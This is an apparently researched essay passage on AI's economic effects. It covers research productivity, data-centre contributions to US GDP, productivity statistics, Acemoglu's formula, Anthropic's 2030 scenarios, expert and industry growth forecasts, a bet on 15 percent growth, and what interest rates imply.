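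In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had access to AI models from mid-2025. There was no significant difference between those with and without access in how many completed a core set of tasks. We can infer little from this about how much today's models can help experienced biologists, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's good answers lead to good laboratory work.

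Experience also seems to matter for using AI well. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews studies of drug companies in which AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty. The firms that gained most had deep knowledge of the field, which helped them recognise when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In mathematics, Lean can reject a bad proof with some computing, but a drug company may find out that a molecule doesn't work only after years of trials.

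### From an idea to higher productivity

A new idea raises productivity only after somebody has tested it, built something with it and persuaded people to use it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never do so, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers on what would follow. Anyone who could use those consequences already had them. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who notes that proving the hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

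Faster matrix multiplication could be more useful, because AI companies spend billions of dollars on chips that do little else, but its value depends on the method's fixed overhead. The exponent leaves that out and shows only how the work grows as matrices get larger. If the ordinary method takes n³ operations and the new one takes a million times n^2.25, the new method is faster only when n is above 100 million, and a matrix of that size has 10 million billion entries. If the overhead were only tenfold, the new method would be faster for any n above about 22 and could save a lot of money. Programmers never adopted the methods with exponents near 2.37 because their overheads were too large. The proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4 doesn't reduce the computing needed, but it means researchers can stop looking for a lower one.

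For drugs, the delay comes from testing. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and nine years to test and approve. If AI cut the discovery stage to one year, patients would get the drug after ten years instead of twelve. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If the share of candidates that pass all their trials rose from 10 to 20 percent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

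### Does AI widen or narrow the search?

AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who rely on it may crowd into subjects that others have already explored. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. This crowding would lead more researchers to duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether AI is already producing new ideas. Hao and colleagues studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. The difference in output probably overstates AI's effect, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing of topics is small, but later discoveries depend on that range.

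Hill and Stein found the opposite in biology. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out through slow experiments. After its introduction, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on those with a known structure.

Theory does not settle the matter either. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms invent by combining existing ideas, and combinations of very different ideas are riskier but more valuable. AI makes these combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But it also helps their rivals, who overtake each new product sooner. Once AI does enough of the research, firms prefer small, safe improvements. The economist Joshua Gans finds roughly the opposite pattern, in which modest AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas and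 only very capable AI draws them towards new ones.

Smaller steps need not mean slower growth if they come more often. A firm that improves its product by 10 percent every five years averages about 1.9 percent a year, so one that improves its product by 3 percent every year grows faster. But the small steps could eventually run out if nobody opens up new fields. In Bazzichi and colleagues' simulation, growth can slow if firms' ambitions shrink quickly enough.

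### Are human minds still necessary?

Mathematical results from 2026 show that AI can find new ideas. AI supplied arguments that mathematicians had missed in decades of trying to answer the same questions. We would call those arguments ideas if a person had thought of them.

For growth, the important claim is that research is limited by the number of people able to do it. This is becoming less true in mathematics and parts of programming, because a company can now buy more research effort by buying more computing. It still seems to hold in other fields. People chose the famous problems long before AI solved them, and Alpöge chose the approach to the hardest one. AI has so far relied heavily on good questions that people accumulated over generations, and METR's test suggests that it is not yet good at coming up with more of them. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude found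 something worth publishing that nobody had specifically asked for.

Research could speed up even if it still needed human judgement. By the earlier formula for weak links, if people kept a tenth of research tasks and σ were 0.5, research effort could rise as much as a hundredfold. But that calculation treats judgement like any other task, which people could do more of once AI had freed their time. If only a few people have the judgement to guide AI as Alpöge did, freeing everyone else's time would help much less.

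The study of AlphaFold2 is the closest AI equivalent to the study of émigré chemists. Biologists did more research on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 had newly supplied, so in that case AI created more work for human researchers.

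## How much has AI added to growth, and what do forecasters expect?

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres adds to output while construction lasts, just as building hotels would. Using AI adds to output only if people produce more with it. As of late 2026, US statistics clearly show the effect of the construction, but the effect of using AI is hard to find.

### The data-centre boom

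The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months.

The first estimate had been 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the increase to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. But quarterly growth varies widely and has been as low as 0.1 percent since the start of 2025, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

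Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for software and 7.5 percent for research and development.

Much of this equipment comes from abroad, which reduces its effect on US output. If a company buys $100 of servers and $80 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so GDP rises by only $20. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adjusts for this. It finds that software, computers, data centres and power facilities contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but that imports offset much of the equipment spending in some quarters.

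Estimates of the boom's total contribution vary widely. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to an estimate of 1.39 percentage points of growth over the four quarters to September 2026. Furman, using a model and allowing for imports, estimated that data centres had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

Building data centres adds to growth only while spending on them keeps rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centres this year and $500 billion next year, the second year's spending keeps GDP high but adds nothing to its growth. The data centres will have a lasting effect only if they make the rest of the economy more productive.

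### Has AI made workers more productive?

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, is the best overview of the evidence. It finds that investment has risen sharply and AI use is growing fast, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. The companies that make AI models now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and some other goods, enough to raise overall inflation. The effects on productivity appear small so far.

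US productivity has been growing faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming and government rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, though longer periods are more informative than a single quarter.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
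| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has been about 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, returning to roughly its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues think AI explains little of this pickup, because most of it came before generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

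If AI were causing the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should be strongest in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues compared industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hotels. Productivity grew faster in the exposed industries, but it had done so before, and the gap has not clearly widened.

This contrasts with experiments in which individual workers complete tasks faster with AI. One reason is that a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the company 10 percent more productive if the code then waits for review. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives said AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

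The statistics are consistent with either a lasting small effect or the early stages of a large one. Earlier technologies took years to raise measured productivity, so the lack of a clear signal in 2026 is only weak evidence against a large effect later. It is stronger evidence against forecasts that depend on AI having already transformed ordinary firms.

### Signs of an approaching acceleration

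In 2021, the American economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy was approaching a singularity. The tests depend on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If computers are a good substitute for workers, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on computers as prices fall. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100 percent, and growth speeds up. If computers are a poor substitute, the share spent on them falls instead, as in Baumol's cost disease.

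Nordhaus therefore looked for rising productivity growth, a rising capital share, capital that grows faster and faster relative to output, and a rising share of information technology within capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that a singularity would have been about a century away.

Two of these indicators have since moved in the direction he was looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This measure excludes farms and government, so it is lower than the usual figure of about 60 percent for the whole economy. Investment in information technology is also growing several times as fast as output. Productivity growth is back near its long-run average but not much above it.

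The low labour share may have causes other than AI. It had been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI, and it falls whenever profits rise faster than pay, whatever the reason. Over the past year, profits per unit of output at US companies outside finance rose by 18.7 percent, while hourly pay across the business sector rose by 0.7 percent after inflation. Strong demand for a few companies' products could produce that pattern even if machines had not taken over any tasks.

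The speed of the fall in the labour share would be a better sign that machines are replacing workers on a large scale. A labour share that fell by ten percentage points every 25 years would take more than a century to approach zero. If it fell by ten points in three years while productivity growth kept rising, large-scale replacement would probably be under way. Nothing like that has happened yet. Soto and colleagues suggest also watching for a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI, which could appear before national totals change.

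### A formula for the next ten years

Many economists forecast AI's effect on productivity with a simple formula:

TFP gain = share of the economy's costs affected × average saving on those costs

Suppose cutting cloth accounts for 20 percent of the tailors' costs and a new tool makes cutting 30 percent cheaper. Their total costs fall by 6 percent, so they can make about 6 percent more coats with the same resources. The formula assumes that they put the time they save to equally good use.

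Daron Acemoglu applied it to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in four steps:

1. AI could affect tasks worth about 20 percent of the economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it worth paying for AI in about 23 percent of those tasks, which makes 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. In early experiments, AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Since labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4 percent.
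4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

He then lowered the estimate further, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his. They start from estimates of what the AI model GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, which covers far more work than Acemoglu counts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending mainly on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating.

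The table shows how much the inputs would have to change to close the gap. Only the top row uses Acemoglu's own numbers, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of costs affected | Average saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 35% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| 47% | 14.4% | 6.8% | 0.7 points |

Acemoglu assumes that firms will find AI worth using for 23 percent of the tasks he considers exposed to it. If they used it for all of those tasks, his estimate would quadruple without any improvement in AI. The 23 percent is probably too low, because it came from a study of image recognition and AI has become much cheaper since then. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods alone make models three times as efficient each year. Acemoglu's figure for the savings on each task is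 harder to judge, because today's AI is far better than the systems in the experiments he used, but firms also have to pay for checking its work and reorganising.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gives a higher estimate. He thinks current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour as those uses spread through the economy over a decade (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"*). He starts from how long the tasks people bring to Claude would normally take. But people choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, so the time it saves them may overstate what a typical firm would save.

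The formula is a reasonable guide to the next few years, but it can't show whether growth will explode because it includes only savings on today's tasks. It leaves out new products, faster research and the extra machines that a richer economy builds, which are the feedback loops that forecasts of explosive growth depend on.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models some of these effects. It compares three possible paths for the US economy with a path without AI. The model uses a σ of 0.5, so slow tasks hold back the rest.

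In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI. In the extreme one, AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work and firms adopt it quickly, so it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, except for total pay, which is calculated from them.

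| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

Total pay hardly differs between the scenarios, even though GDP differs by $10 trillion, because almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs ends up 34 percent higher.

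The substantial scenario adds an average of about 2 percentage points a year to growth over four years, roughly doubling it. In the extreme scenario, growth accelerates to 15 percent a year in 2030. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the ordinary growth of 2026 is consistent with all three.

In the model, faster research raises output per hour by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because the model uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which a one-time rise in research effort increases the stock of ideas slowly, and because physical tasks such as laboratory work limit how much AI can raise research effort.

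A rough calculation shows why the second of these assumptions matters so much. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 1.3 percent a year and β is 3.1. If AI raised total research effort by 10 percent, productivity after four years would be only about half a percent higher than without AI. If AI doubled research effort immediately, productivity would be about 4.5 percent higher. Neither increase would transform the economy by 2030, but the gap between them is large, and nobody knows how much physical work will limit research.

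*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* calls its research effects "likely a lower bound". The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. It also has no advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030, and it does not treat computing power separately from other capital. In other ways the scenarios are too optimistic, because the model leaves out financial crises, catastrophes caused by AI, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work.

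Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects. Some critics might expect it to exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors, and others might expect it to play down job losses. Charles Jones, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory, co-wrote the model. According to the author note in a Chinese edition of his *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. Anthropic first approached him after he had finished that article, so the job does not cast doubt on his earlier work.

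Anthropic publishes its assumptions and lets readers change them. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, though it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

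The scenarios are not forecasts, and Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them. They are most useful for working out what a prediction assumes. For example, anyone who expects 15 percent growth by 2030 has to believe that AI will take over nearly half of cognitive work within four years. Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. The typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about 10 percent of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme one.

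### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked five groups to forecast the US economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. That is noticeably higher than the typical predictions of government agencies and private forecasters, which are 2.0 percent over the next several years and 1.7 percent in the long run, but it is not unusual by historical standards.

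The researchers also described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what would happen to the economy in each.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow | write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and handle half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day |
| Moderate | handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, drive anywhere a person can, and wash dishes as fast as a person |
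| Rapid | surpass people at most cognitive and physical work, and finish years of research in months or days |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance. AI already seems close to the slow scenario in software, since the best public models have a 50 percent success rate in METR's tests on tasks that take people 27 hours. However, these tidy test tasks are easier than real freelance jobs.

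The forecasts for the rapid scenario are surprisingly cautious. Economists predicted growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050. Experts as a whole predicted about 4 percent, so the other experts, including those in the AI industry, seem to have been somewhat more optimistic. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent, and attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

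These answers are hard to reconcile with standard growth models. If AI and robots could do most human work at no more than human cost by 2030, models such as Erdil and Besiroglu's would predict far more than 4 percent growth by 2050, unless something else held it back. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and government responses. They also noted that no technology has moved US growth far from its trend for long. These are good reasons for caution about 2030, but weaker ones for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt the technology.

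The respondents may have reasoned mainly from past growth rates rather than working out what the scenario implied. The survey is therefore good evidence of what experts believe, but limited evidence of how an economy with such machines would behave. The respondents also gave their forecasts before AI settled a series of famous mathematical problems later in 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

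Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mostly from differing views of how very capable AI would affect growth, rather than how likely such AI is. They could separate the two because each person gave a probability for each AI scenario and a growth forecast for it.

For example, suppose growth is 2 percent unless AI progress is rapid. If two people agree that rapid progress would bring 4 percent growth, but one gives it a 20 percent chance and the other 60 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 3.2 percent. If they instead agree on a 40 percent chance, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3 percent growth and the other 10 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 5.2 percent. In the survey, growth forecasts for the rapid scenario varied widely, even among economists.

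Better AI will not automatically make technologists and economists agree. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. But the disagreement should narrow once highly capable AI has been in use for some years, because people will then have evidence about its economic effects.

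### Forecasts from the AI industry

People who build AI tend to predict much faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas collected several of these forecasts.

| Forecaster | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's own baseline | next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | not specified | 10–15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | the decade from 2024 | could reach 30% or more |
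| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | the 2030s | doublings of the economy |

Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean that the economy would double every year, or grow by 100 percent. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the prediction. Musk's forecasts for the near future are much lower. On 18 September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4 percent in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he predicted only that growth would exceed 3.3 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). The economist Gad Levanon similarly expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, EconoTimes reported in November.

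AI developers know more than economists about what the next systems will be able to do, but that knowledge is less useful for judging how quickly a hospital or a building firm will change. Moll and Imas suggest that developers generalise from their own workplaces, which AI has already changed a great deal, and that some may be thinking wishfully. Economists could be making the opposite mistake by relying on evidence from 150 years in which nothing could replace a human mind.

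Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in the company's extreme scenario, under conditions resembling a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which about 80 percent of people in each of several groups thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030.

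### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who think explosive growth could come soon. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession does not count. Only humans count as people when GDP per person is calculated.

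MacAskill's side, which bet on fast growth, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is at least that high, and Moll's side should think it is lower.

The two sides of the bet may disagree more than the odds suggest. The fast-growth side can win only if incomes have risen sharply, and money is worth less to people who have just become much richer. Someone on that side who cared only about the payout would therefore want better than even terms. But people also make public bets to show that they are serious, or for fun, and MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

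The threshold is very high. Moll would win if growth rose to 10 percent a year and stayed there, even though income per person would then double every seven years. Even the 15 percent growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario might fall just short in 2030, because it is growth in total GDP, which includes population growth. The result will show whether growth became explosive by 2033, but it will show little about whether AI had a large effect.

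### What interest rates imply

Investors also reveal their expectations through the interest rates at which they lend. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. A standard formula is:

Real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent.

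In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that low long-term interest rates meant markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. Fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who doubt they will be alive in thirty years have little reason to save for then. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid between 2 and 3 percent in 2025, so investors as a group did not think explosive growth was likely.

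Interest rates are much less informative about smaller chances of very fast growth. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth and an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth. If they expect whichever rate occurs to last ten years, the formula gives a ten-year interest rate of about 5 percent, compared with 3 percent if they were certain of 2 percent growth. If they expect it to last thirty years, the thirty-year rate rises by less than one percentage point. Investors value future money most if growth stays slow, because they would be poorer, so long-term bond prices depend largely on that possibility.

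A rise of that size would also be hard to interpret. Real rates could rise because governments borrow more, or because technology companies need trillions of dollars for data centres, whether or not the data centres are profitable. Many bondholders, such as pension funds, buy for reasons that have little to do with expected growth. Low rates are good evidence that most investors do not expect 30 percent growth, but they cannot show that the 20 percent chance in Moll's bet is too high.
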